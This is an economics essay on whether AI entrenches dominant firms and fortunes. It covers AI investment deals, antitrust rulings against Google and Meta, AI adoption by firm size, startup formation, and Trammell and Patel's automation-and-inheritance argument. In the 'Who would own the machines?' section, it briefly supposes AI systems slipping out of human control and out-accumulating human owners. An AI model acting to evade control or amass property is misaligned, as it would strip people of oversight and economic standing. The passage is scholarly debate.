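Anthropic depends on a wider range of investors and suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by late 2024, and Google more than $3 billion by early 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia promised up to $15 billion more in November 2025. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so no single supplier can easily shut it out. SKEMA reports that Anthropic's share of American companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to about 40% in 2025, while OpenAI had about 27%.

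Both companies used incumbents' money to grow from small laboratories into contenders for the top of the economy, which is evidence against the idea that such investments mainly suppress challengers. But the investors faced strong rivals, and each wanted a developer as a partner. If one cloud firm gained a large lead over the others, it would have less reason to offer good terms to the next start-up like Anthropic.

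### What courts and regulators have done

In the most important decision so far, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. The US Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts instead, and made Google share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors. The remedies last six years. Google can still pay for default placement, though Mehta later limited those contracts to one year.

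He saw less need for drastic measures in large part because he concluded that generative AI developers were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app and allowed AI developers to apply for the shared data. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

An experiment in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what the remedy can achieve. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points, but when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them preferred to keep it. A challenger therefore gains more from having people try its product than from being listed as an option. The ban on exclusivity lets phone makers offer such trials,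 but Google can usually pay more for the default because it has more to lose.

Authorities have been more cautious about purchases and partnerships. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025 because a forced sale could have unintended effects on AI competition. That month Britain's CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so the regulator could not investigate the partnership as a merger. In November another American judge, James Boasberg, rejected the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed, and its chairman said in January 2026 that the agency would also look at deals to hire start-ups' staff.

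European authorities moved faster on access to customers, which matters because a start-up may run out of money long before an ordinary antitrust case ends. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that excluded rival chatbots, before the terms had taken full effect. The European Commission also opened a case. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee, though a high enough fee could still keep small rivals out.

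These measures probably make dominant firms somewhat more likely to be displaced in search and AI assistants, where they give companies that already have good products access to data and distribution. They do much less in chips and cloud computing, which *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) still identifies as the industry's main bottleneck. Challengers there depend mostly on the giants' willingness to compete with one another by selling their own chips to outsiders and renting data centres to rivals.

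## Whether using AI favours large firms or new ones

Most companies will never train a frontier model or own an AI data centre. They will use AI in their ordinary work, which could help either large firms or new ones. A chain of 1,000 shops might spend $4 million a year on pricing analysts, or $4,000 a shop. An independent shop could never afford such a team. If an AI service does the same work for $3,000 a shop each year, the independent can buy it at the same price per shop as the chain.

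But suppose the service works well only after a firm has spent $500,000 organising its records and retraining its staff. That costs the chain $500 a shop, while a firm with ten shops pays $50,000 a shop. The chain also has more sales records for the service to use, and enough cash to get through a difficult reorganisation. AI therefore helps new firms most when the rented service works well with little added by the user, and large firms most when the user has to add a lot.

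### AI investment before ChatGPT

The best-known evidence suggests that AI favours large firms. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used résumés to measure how many AI specialists worked at listed American companies between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's share of AI workers went with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. The link was much stronger among companies that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

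AI investment probably caused some of this growth. Sales rose two to three years after companies invested, and those companies had not been growing unusually fast before. Some had long recruited from universities that were strong in AI research, which made it easier to hire specialists once demand rose sharply. Babina and colleagues found the same pattern in the growth attributable to this hiring advantage. The companies grew mainly by developing new products, and their sales per worker did not change.

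*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out that a company can also grow by taking customers from its competitors. Babina and colleagues found that total sales rose in industries that invested more in AI, but they counted only listed companies, so their totals would miss sales lost by private rivals. The smaller firms in their sample are therefore small listed companies rather than start-ups.

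The study also predates generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code on request. In the 2010s, a company that wanted AI usually had to hire scarce specialists and train a model on its own data, and large firms could do both more easily. Firms can now rent a model that already works. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) count a firm as adopting AI when it installs an AI product, rather than when it hires specialists. They find that adopters later patent more, and that larger firms do not account for most of the effect. Because this finding concerns patents rather than sales, it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that AI favours large firms less when firms can buy it ready-made.

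Large firms keep another advantage even when everyone rents the same AI tools. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, found that earlier information technology helped large firms most because they could copy an efficient routine across many sites and markets. Similarly, a chain that learns to schedule staff with AI in one shop can use the same method in all its others.

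### AI use by firm size

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
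| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest firms are less than twice as likely to use AI as the smallest. The gap is much wider in proprietary software, where a few hundred firms do most of the investing. AI use varies little among firms with up to 49 employees, and those with one to four use it slightly more than those with five to nineteen.

The trend favoured larger firms for part of the year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026 but did not change significantly among smaller ones. From May to October, use among firms with up to four employees rose by at least three percentage points from under 20%, roughly as much as among the largest firms. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower but not comparable, because the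 Bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

A larger firm is also more likely to answer yes simply because it has more people. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of using AI in a way the firm would report. A firm with four employees then has a 4% chance of answering yes, and a firm with 250 has a 92% chance, although AI matters equally little in both. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), makes the same general point and concludes that adoption rates alone cannot show which firms gain more.

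Other data suggest that age and industry matter at least as much as size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a business payments company. It shows that paid AI use has spread fastest among large and medium-sized firms, but differs much more by industry than by firm size.

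Few firms of any size have reorganised around AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing. Firms that used it more widely tended to perform better, though this may be because successful firms have more money to experiment. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. It's therefore too early for adoption to have changed many firms' rank.

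### More new firms, with fewer employees

American business applications have risen by 24% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most strongly in the industries most exposed to AI, according to figures from the trading firm Citadel Securities reported in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). The firm counted 5.6 million applications in 2025.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*, Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, and the Bureau expects 27,867 of them, about 5.6%, to produce a business with a payroll within a year. Counting businesses with a payroll may become less useful if AI lets more businesses grow without hiring anyone.

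A study of China provides stronger evidence that AI caused some of the new entry. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, mapped more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 onto cells of about 5 square kilometres. They compared cells with an AI patent filed in the 2010s to other cells in the same city, assuming that people in the first group could make better use of generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, the AI cells each gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, or about 51,000 a quarter in total, which was 6% of all new firms in China. Cells with many patents in other fields had no comparable rise, which makes a general boom in innovative districts a less likely explanation.

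Small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan, accounted for the whole increase. They had fewer shareholders than before, and more of their founders were starting a business for the first time. Entry by larger firms fell, which could reduce turnover at the top if it means fewer well-funded challengers. But experienced founders also chose to start smaller, so some businesses that would have registered as larger firms may have started with less capital instead. Registration data can't show which of the new firms will grow.

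Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed American start-ups for longer in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*. The 94,789 start-ups in their sample were founded between 2018 and 2021 and averaged about 11 employees and $686,000 in annual sales. The researchers estimated what share of each start-up's tasks generative AI could affect, then compared more exposed start-ups with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release.

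Employment at a fully exposed start-up fell by 8% relative to one with no exposure. The average start-up had an exposure of 31%, which implies a fall of about 2.5%. More exposed start-ups were also 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee, and 21% more likely to receive venture capital. Gupta and colleagues compared start-ups with each other and did not test whether the more exposed ones were catching up with large incumbents. The fall in employment was largest where founders had a technical background, so the effect did not depend on access to AI alone.

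Investors responded by spreading their money more widely. Venture capital firms that specialised in exposed markets made 7% more investments, while their average first investment shrank by 12%. Those markets also gained 6% more start-ups.

It may have become cheaper to start a company but not to grow one. American technology start-ups at their Series A, usually the first large funding round, had 57 employees on average in 2020 and 47 in 2025, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported by Learning News. Over the same period, the amount they raised rose from $10 million to $15 million. AI only partly explains the smaller teams. Carta's *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups* notes that hiring would probably have slowed anyway after the venture capital boom of 2021.

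Investors seem willing to value small teams highly. *AI-Native Firms* finds that start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than others of the same age and industry, but similar valuations. Their value per employee is therefore about a third higher, although a valuation is only a forecast of success.

### Renting expertise

AI could favour new firms because it lets an entrepreneur rent skills that once required a hire. An incumbent's legal department or design team protects it less if a newcomer can buy an hour of comparable work. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier technologies often required a large investment before they were useful, whereas a start-up can pay for generative AI by usage and needs no data of its own.

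The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much hired work AI agents can replace. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

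A founder still can't hand everything over to an AI agent. If a new product needs five such projects and each has an independent 41.3% chance of success, the agent has about a 1% chance of completing all five. On average it would complete two, and the founder would need to know enough to tell which ones had succeeded. Established firms can use the same agents, and they have more paid work for the agents to replace.

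The research on entry is also dated because AI has improved so quickly. The Chinese data end in 2024 and the American start-up data in 2025, so these studies mostly cover a period when AI agents failed at nearly all freelance projects. Today's agents could have much larger effects on both new firms and incumbents.

A challenger doesn't always need a technology giant or a venture capital firm to pay for its growth. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, started in 2020 and has passed $1 billion in annual revenue without taking outside investment. That revenue is more than 1,400 times the average sales in Gupta and colleagues' sample.

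But Surge's success alone cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because founders who tried something similar and failed attract little attention. It also cannot show that Surge succeeded because of cheap AI labour. The company started two years before ChatGPT's release and grew by supplying the AI boom. It also relies on outside contractors to write and grade examples, so its headcount understates how much human work its revenue requires.

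### When head office can use local know-how

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will make firms larger. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. A café manager, for example, knows what her neighbours like to eat, while a distant head office does not. If she owns the café, she has a strong reason to keep learning, because she can still profit from what she knows if she falls out with head office. As long as nobody else can obtain her knowledge, it makes sense for her to own the café.

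AI could change this by extracting the same knowledge from sales records and customers' messages. Head office could then own both the café and the know-how, and coordinate it with other cafés. In a model with two managers, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which running the cafés together raises the value of a manager's additional effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that she could obtain without head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. It can also win below that threshold, depending on how much head office itself contributes.

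Head office also has to process the information. If it can handle only K of its N cafés at once, and the managers are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed 2.4 if head office can handle half of them, but only 1.2 if AI lets it handle them all. Small gains from coordination would then justify a large chain.

Some retailers centralised decisions in this way long before generative AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that single-shop firms' share of American retail sales fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Chains also had other advantages, such as bulk buying, so the decline does not show how much moving knowledge to the centre contributed.

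The same reasoning can favour small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI may also spread head office's know-how outwards. An independent café could rent the purchasing and scheduling expertise that used to be a reason to join a chain. They expect centralisation to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. An airline fits that description better than cafés in different towns do, because one late flight disrupts many others. They also list limits on centralisation, including rare situations that AI handles badly and laws that require human decisions.

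The model predicts more concentration, but the largest firms need not be the ones that dominate today. A new company could buy hundreds of cafés from retiring owners, run them with AI and overtake an old chain that was slow to change.

### Why more entry may not displace leaders

Entry can surge without an equal change at the top, as happened on Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software products. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches there between April 2020 and July 2025 in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release and had nearly doubled from their 2022 level by 2025. Launches by people working alone grew nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

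Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of each day's top ten products rose from 50% to 53%. Teams of five or more gained the most. Users' votes and comments determine the ranking, and a large team may have more friends who can vote and comment, so a high rank doesn't prove that a product is better. Still, generative AI seems to have helped individuals launch products more than it helped them reach the top ten.

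In 2022 the site had about 80 launches a day, so a typical product had a 12% chance of making the top ten. With twice as many launches, that chance is 6%. Most newcomers also stop early, and the share of solo products with no update in their first year rose from 95.1% to 97%.

A new firm has to grow for a long time to displace a leading company. At 50% a year, a start-up with sales of $686,000 needs almost 24 years to reach $10 billion. Doubling the number of such start-ups would not shorten that time, though it would make an exceptional start-up more likely. If AI raised the growth rate to 70%, the time needed would fall to about 18 years.

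Cheaper development can also make an incumbent's other advantages more important. Suppose an accounting program costs $500,000 to develop. An established firm spends another $100,000 selling it to existing customers, while a newcomer spends $1 million finding customers. The newcomer's total cost is $1.5 million, two and a half times the incumbent's $600,000. If AI cuts development to $50,000 for both, the newcomer's total falls to $1.05 million, seven times the incumbent's $150,000. The newcomer needs less money than before but is more vulnerable if the incumbent starts a price war. Finding customers may also become more expensive as more newcomers compete for the same advertising space.

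Trust becomes more valuable for similar reasons. A hospital buying software for patient records wants a supplier that will still be fixing faults in ten years. When many products are soon abandoned by their makers, the hospital has more reason to choose a well-known supplier. Kim and colleagues add that launching early exposes a product to rapid imitation. An incumbent that copies a newcomer's best feature can offer it to millions of customers straight away.

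Agents may eventually weaken these advantages too. If a company's agent can test twenty accounting programs in an afternoon and move the records to the best one, a well-known brand will matter less, and customers will have less reason to stay with a supplier to avoid the trouble of switching.

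## Automation of labour and the permanence of fortunes

People who reach the top without a large inheritance usually do it by founding a company. That might no longer be possible if AI systems could do every kind of work, including a founder's. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Within that group, wealth would flow to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. Trammell and Patel do not say when this would happen.

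Thomas Piketty argued that inequality grows from one generation to the next until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. In "Capital in the 22nd Century", Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that AI could make his claim true in the future.

### From complements to substitutes

A carpenter gains little from an extra hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and carpenters can charge more because they are the scarce input. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital lowers the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. When the rich save more in such an economy, returns fall and wages rise, which limits how much the gap between the rich and everyone else can widen.

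Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think this describes the economy so far. The capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, although one American series recently reached 44%. Countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

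Robots that could do any job, including building more robots, would not need hands to go with them. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes, meaning that accumulating capital would raise the capital share. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one. This elasticity measures how strongly firms shift from workers to machines when workers become relatively more expensive. In the standard formula, the capital share a obeys

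a / (1 − a) = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. The table starts from a capital share of 35% and holds technology fixed.

| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 35% | 35% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 63% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 84% |

The actual capital share never collapsed as it does in the middle column, because inventions kept making each worker more productive. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding workers.

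### Why fortunes would diverge

The rich already save a larger share of their income than other people, and they can often earn higher returns on their savings. Today, falling returns on capital keep this advantage from compounding indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear once capital no longer needs labour.

They also expect the best investments to remain hard for ordinary savers to reach. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Investors find it hard to judge a firm whose value lies in secret technology, so such firms tend to raise money from a few large backers who can afford to investigate. Of the publicly traded shares held by American households, the wealthiest 1% own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about 50% of their wealth in real estate, usually the family home, which contributes nothing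 to making chips or robots.

Founders currently disrupt this process, because the biggest new fortunes go partly to people who were not big investors before. Trammell and Patel write that this disruption would end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". If an AI system started a successful company, the profits would go to the system's owner.

Fortunes also shrink when heirs squander them or owners give them away. Trusts already restrain heirs, and an AI trustee might follow its instructions more faithfully than a human one. Owners who lived much longer would also need heirs less. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but one that earned 20% could do that and still grow by about 14%.

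### Two savers

Suppose all fortunes earn 20% a year. One family saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows at 18%, while another saves 70% and grows at 14%. With continuous growth, the ratio of the first fortune to the second doubles about every 17 years. If the thriftier family starts with a thousandth of the other's wealth, it catches up after

ln(1,000) / 0.04 ≈ 173 years

If both families save 90%, it never catches up.

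Today's richest people could still lose their places under this argument, as the leader does in the example. A billionaire who spent freely would eventually fall behind a more patient one. Near the bottom of a rich list this could happen fairly soon, since a family with half the wealth of a less thrifty one on the list would overtake it in 17 years. Turnover would end only after the most determined savers had reached the top, because no one below them would be saving at a higher rate.

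A person with no capital and no wages would have nothing to save, however patient they were, and so could not start building a fortune.

### Three separate claims

The argument combines claims about the capital share, inequality and who stays richest, and these claims rest on different premises.

| Premise | Capital share approaches 100% | Inequality keeps growing | The same people stay on top |
|---|---|---|---|
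| Machines replace labour and capital keeps accumulating | Needed | Needed, or saving by the rich lowers returns | Helpful, because it stops people from working their way up |
| The rich save more or earn more | Not needed | Needed, unless luck drives fortunes apart | Not needed, since equal growth also preserves the order |
| Returns differ little between fortunes | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
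| Outsiders no longer found leading companies | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Fortunes survive death, heirs, gifts and taxes | Not needed | Mostly needed | Needed |

Turnover can stop completely even when inequality is no longer growing. Trammell and Patel consider a fully automated economy in which everyone pays the same tax rate, saves at the same rate, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. Nobody in this economy would ever move up or down the ranking. They guess that income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63.

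A high capital share also matters less for turnover at the top than it does for most people's incomes. Someone who saves $100,000 of wages a year and earns a 7% return has about $20 million after 40 years, less than 0.5% of the minimum needed to make the *Forbes* 400 in 2026. Very few people have ever joined the list by saving their wages. If labour kept half of national income but AI systems founded all the important companies, the list could still freeze.

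### Would returns still differ?

Even when their owners save equally, fortunes can change rank if some investments do much better than others. As with the Forbes fortunes, a higher average return keeps members in place, while more widely dispersed returns move them around. The random growth formula can be applied to an automated economy. Suppose a leader is ten times as rich as a rival and both save equally. If each fortune's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 23%, roughly what Gomez found for the 2010s, the rival has a 16% chance of being ahead after 50 years. If the standard deviation is only 5%, as it might be for very broad portfolios, the chance is about one in 500,000. If the leader's fortune also grew four percentage points a year faster, the rival's chance would be 3% with the 23% standard deviation.

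Fast-changing technology should keep returns uneven for anyone with a concentrated holding. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, which would halve the value of a stock of chips in about two years. They also note that most of the profit from past inventions went to owners of complementary assets rather than to the inventors. Railways, for instance, enriched people who had goods to ship. Today's leading AI investors could therefore back the wrong part of the industry.

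But the main reason for concentrated holdings may weaken. Founders keep large stakes partly to stay in control, and partly because investors like them to have a personal interest in the company's success. An AI manager might not need that incentive, so the company's owner could spread their wealth across thousands of firms.

Better advice could also make portfolios more alike. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI investment advice, which leaves appetite for risk as the main difference. They refer to the Kelly rule, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the rule sets the stake at a fifth of one's wealth, and a typical fortune then grows by about 2% a bet. Staking half raises the average gain from 4% to 10% a bet, but a few big winners account for that higher average,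 and the typical fortune shrinks by about 3% a bet.

Over a long enough period, people who invest in roughly this way end up owning nearly everything. If they all have the same information, they also hold much the same assets, so their fortunes rise and fall together and their ranking by wealth barely changes.

Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone who is not already rich to take unusually large risks, while warning that most who do will go bust. If a risky investment has the same expected return as the leader's portfolio, someone with a thousandth of the leader's wealth has at most about one chance in a thousand of catching up. If 100,000 such people made independent bets, up to 100 might succeed, enough to fill a quarter of a list of the 400 richest people. But they would need access to such volatile investments on fair terms, which small savers might not get.

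Dispersion may also fall because investing broadly has become easier. In a June 2026 interview, Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything partly because it used to be hard to invest in the whole economy. A small fraction of the companies of a century ago produced most of the later gains, and a family that missed them fell behind. An heir can now buy an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company. Trammell expects the recent growth of private companies to interrupt the long trend towards easier access only temporarily. Easier access would narrow the gap between rich and ordinary investors' returns, but it would also help incompetent heirs keep up with the economy.

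### Automation can raise inequality without slowing turnover

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, present a model in which these effects are easy to tell apart. Households accumulate wealth until a "dissipation shock" leaves them with only their wages. The shock stands for anything that ends a fortune, such as a death without heirs or a ruinous investment, and has probability p each year.

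Automation increases the demand for capital. Because households supply more capital only if it pays more, the return on wealth rises permanently. In the basic version of the model, the return exceeds households' rate of impatience by

p × γ × α

where α is the capital share after depreciation, and γ measures how strongly households prefer to keep their spending steady over time. The result is that total wealth, including the value of future wages, grows at a rate of pα between shocks.

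Shocks reduce the number of surviving households at rate p, while the survivors' wealth grows at rate pα. The tail index ζ is therefore p/(pα), or 1/α. Among households with the same wage, the share of wealth held by the top 1% depends only on α.

| Capital share after depreciation | Share of wealth held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 80% | 40% |

These shares are unrealistically low because the basic model leaves out risky investments. A version that includes them comes much closer to actual inequality at the top.

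In the model, a household drops out of the top group only when a shock hits it, so its annual risk of displacement is p, whatever the capital share. If p is 4%, half of the top group is gone in about 17 years both before and after automation, even though automation makes the group much richer. A freeze would require p to fall, perhaps to 0.5%, so Trammell and Patel's predictions about trusts, long lives and AI trustees matter more for permanence than their prediction about the capital share.

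Some evidence suggests that returns have moved in the direction the model predicts. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. In their simulation, automating routine jobs accounts for about 75% of the rise in American income inequality at the very top. But they assume that automation caused the whole decline in labour's share of GDP, which probably overstates its effect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which builds on their model, cites research by the economist Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and markups.

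### Would labour's share really vanish?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but objects that the share could stop rising at, say, 70% rather than approach 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, the share can approach 100% only if capital keeps accumulating without limit, and investors will add capital only while the return covers their costs. AI equipment may lose 30% of its value a year, largely because newer equipment is better, and savers want perhaps another 3% a year for waiting. The annual return before depreciation would therefore have to stay above 33% forever.

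Suppose that, in the earlier formula, σ is 2, the capital share starts at 35%, and machines initially return 60% a year before depreciation. Returns fall as machines multiply, reaching the 33% hurdle when capital per worker is about 10.6 times its initial level. Accumulation stops there, with a capital share of 64%. Wages are nearly 80% higher than at the start because each worker has far more equipment. If σ is 5, however, the return never falls below 46%, so accumulation continues and labour's share falls towards zero.

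Both outcomes involve easy substitution, so "gross substitutes" alone is not enough to decide between them. Albrecht's point is strongest for the decades in which AI can do most jobs but not all, and weaker under complete automation, when people would no longer be better than machines at anything.

People may also go on paying for human work because a human does it. In an experiment that the economist Alex Imas described to Patel, buyers offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, their offers for the human-made print fell sharply, but their offers for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person could keep a well-paid job even if machines did everything else.

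Trammell replied that the result depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. If they tire quickly, they will spend more on singers and doctors, and labour's share could rise. Trammell instead expects people to keep finding new things to buy, and singers to keep receiving a negligible share of spending. An economist in medieval Mongolia who imagined a surplus of horses, yogurt and yurts might have wrongly predicted the same shift towards singers and doctors. Trammell also thinks that anyone with an unlimited appetite for machines, for example to colonise space, will save more than people who prefer concerts and will eventually own most of the wealth.

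Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine a different limit. Building more machines takes savings, some of which come from workers, so fast automation could reduce its own funding by lowering wages. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings.

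Suppose national income is 100, automation requires investment of 24 a year, and owners save 40% of their income. If owners receive half of national income, they save 20 and need the other 4 from workers. If their share rises to 62%, they save 24.3 even if national income has fallen to 98, and can fund the investment themselves. Breakaway can therefore result from a shift of income towards owners, without any growth in output.

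Workers' incomes need not collapse at that point. In Edhan and Hellman's model, average pay in the surviving jobs can rise even as the number of jobs falls. But breakaway would affect who can buy into successful companies. Firms accept the costs of a stock market listing partly to reach more investors, and a few very rich owners who could provide all the funding themselves would have little reason to sell shares to the public.

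Land could limit accumulation too. Natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, but that share could become very large once robot factories and solar panels fill the available space. Today, the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If such land became the bottleneck, its owners might become richer than the owners of robots, and they would be unusually hard to displace because nobody can manufacture more land.

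### Who would own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the logic sound but the world it describes implausible. He lists several unstated premises, including that humans survive, keep control of the AI systems, remain the main owners of capital, and have secure property rights however much they own. If AI systems could hold property themselves, the best investors among them would soon own more than any human family. If they couldn't, the legal system might not last, because it would exclude the most capable participants in the economy.

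These possibilities would produce turnover, though of an unwelcome kind. A government that confiscated the largest fortunes would remove every member of a rich list at once. A ruling group with a robot army could do the same and then keep its own place for a very long time. The saving example doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that the owners' legal claims will be upheld.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even when workers are no longer economically necessary. They argue that political power can also rest on the ability to cause destruction, and that AI may spread that ability widely. Mowshowitz endorses the AI researcher Jan Kulveit's reply that humans would also lose their military usefulness. Neither side has much evidence, since no state has yet done without both its citizens' labour and their military service.

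### What could restore turnover

Most proposals aim to reduce inequality, but their effects on turnover can be quite different from their effects on inequality. A one-time tax at the same rate on all large fortunes leaves their order unchanged. In November 2026, Californians voted on a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. If fortunes grew at 18% a year, as the thrifty family's does in the example, they would recover from such a tax in less than four months.

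California voters rejected the proposed billionaire tax by 52% to 48%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, which only another ballot measure can reverse. But they extended a higher income tax on people earning over $371,000, so they weren't against taxing the rich in general.

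Billionaires spent $378 million on the campaign against California's wealth tax (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, more than 13 times what the whole campaign cost. Political resistance is cheap for people with very large fortunes relative to what they stand to lose, which is a problem for any plan that relies on voters to stop entrenchment later.

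A yearly tax on only the largest fortunes would do more. If it reduced their growth from 18% to 14%, a family with a tenth as much wealth and the same saving rate could catch up in about 58 years instead of never, provided it stayed below the threshold at which it would owe the tax too. The tax would therefore narrow gaps, but a smaller fortune would still need better luck or a higher saving rate to overtake a larger one.

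Trammell and Patel favour heavier taxes on large inheritances, because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Roughly half of what people leave behind is money they hadn't planned to leave. But at 18% growth, a family would earn back a 40% inheritance tax in under three years. Mowshowitz points out that the tax would also raise nothing from owners who didn't die.

They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their income, so that the fortunes of the most determined savers cannot outgrow everyone else's. In the two-family example, requiring everybody to spend at least 30% of their income would cut the thriftier family's growth from 18% to 14%, the same as the other family's. Inequality between the families would stop changing, but the poorer and thriftier one would lose its only way of catching up. A rule meant to encourage turnover would therefore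 have to exempt smaller fortunes. It would also have to define spending, since a billionaire could report an investment in a private research laboratory as spending on a hobby.

Governments could also widen access to private investments by letting banks put savers' deposits into them or by making it easier for companies to go public. Another option is universal basic capital, in which the state gives everybody shares. Patel noted that the shares would be hard to choose, because a government might hand out shares in Anthropic just before a robotics company took its place. Broad ownership would reduce the advantage of the rich, but it would not produce many new leaders if everyone held the same fund.

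Owners can respond to any tax on capital by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns from both countries in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 20% this takes just over two years, and at 100% about seven months. Robot factories that need no local workers could be built almost anywhere.

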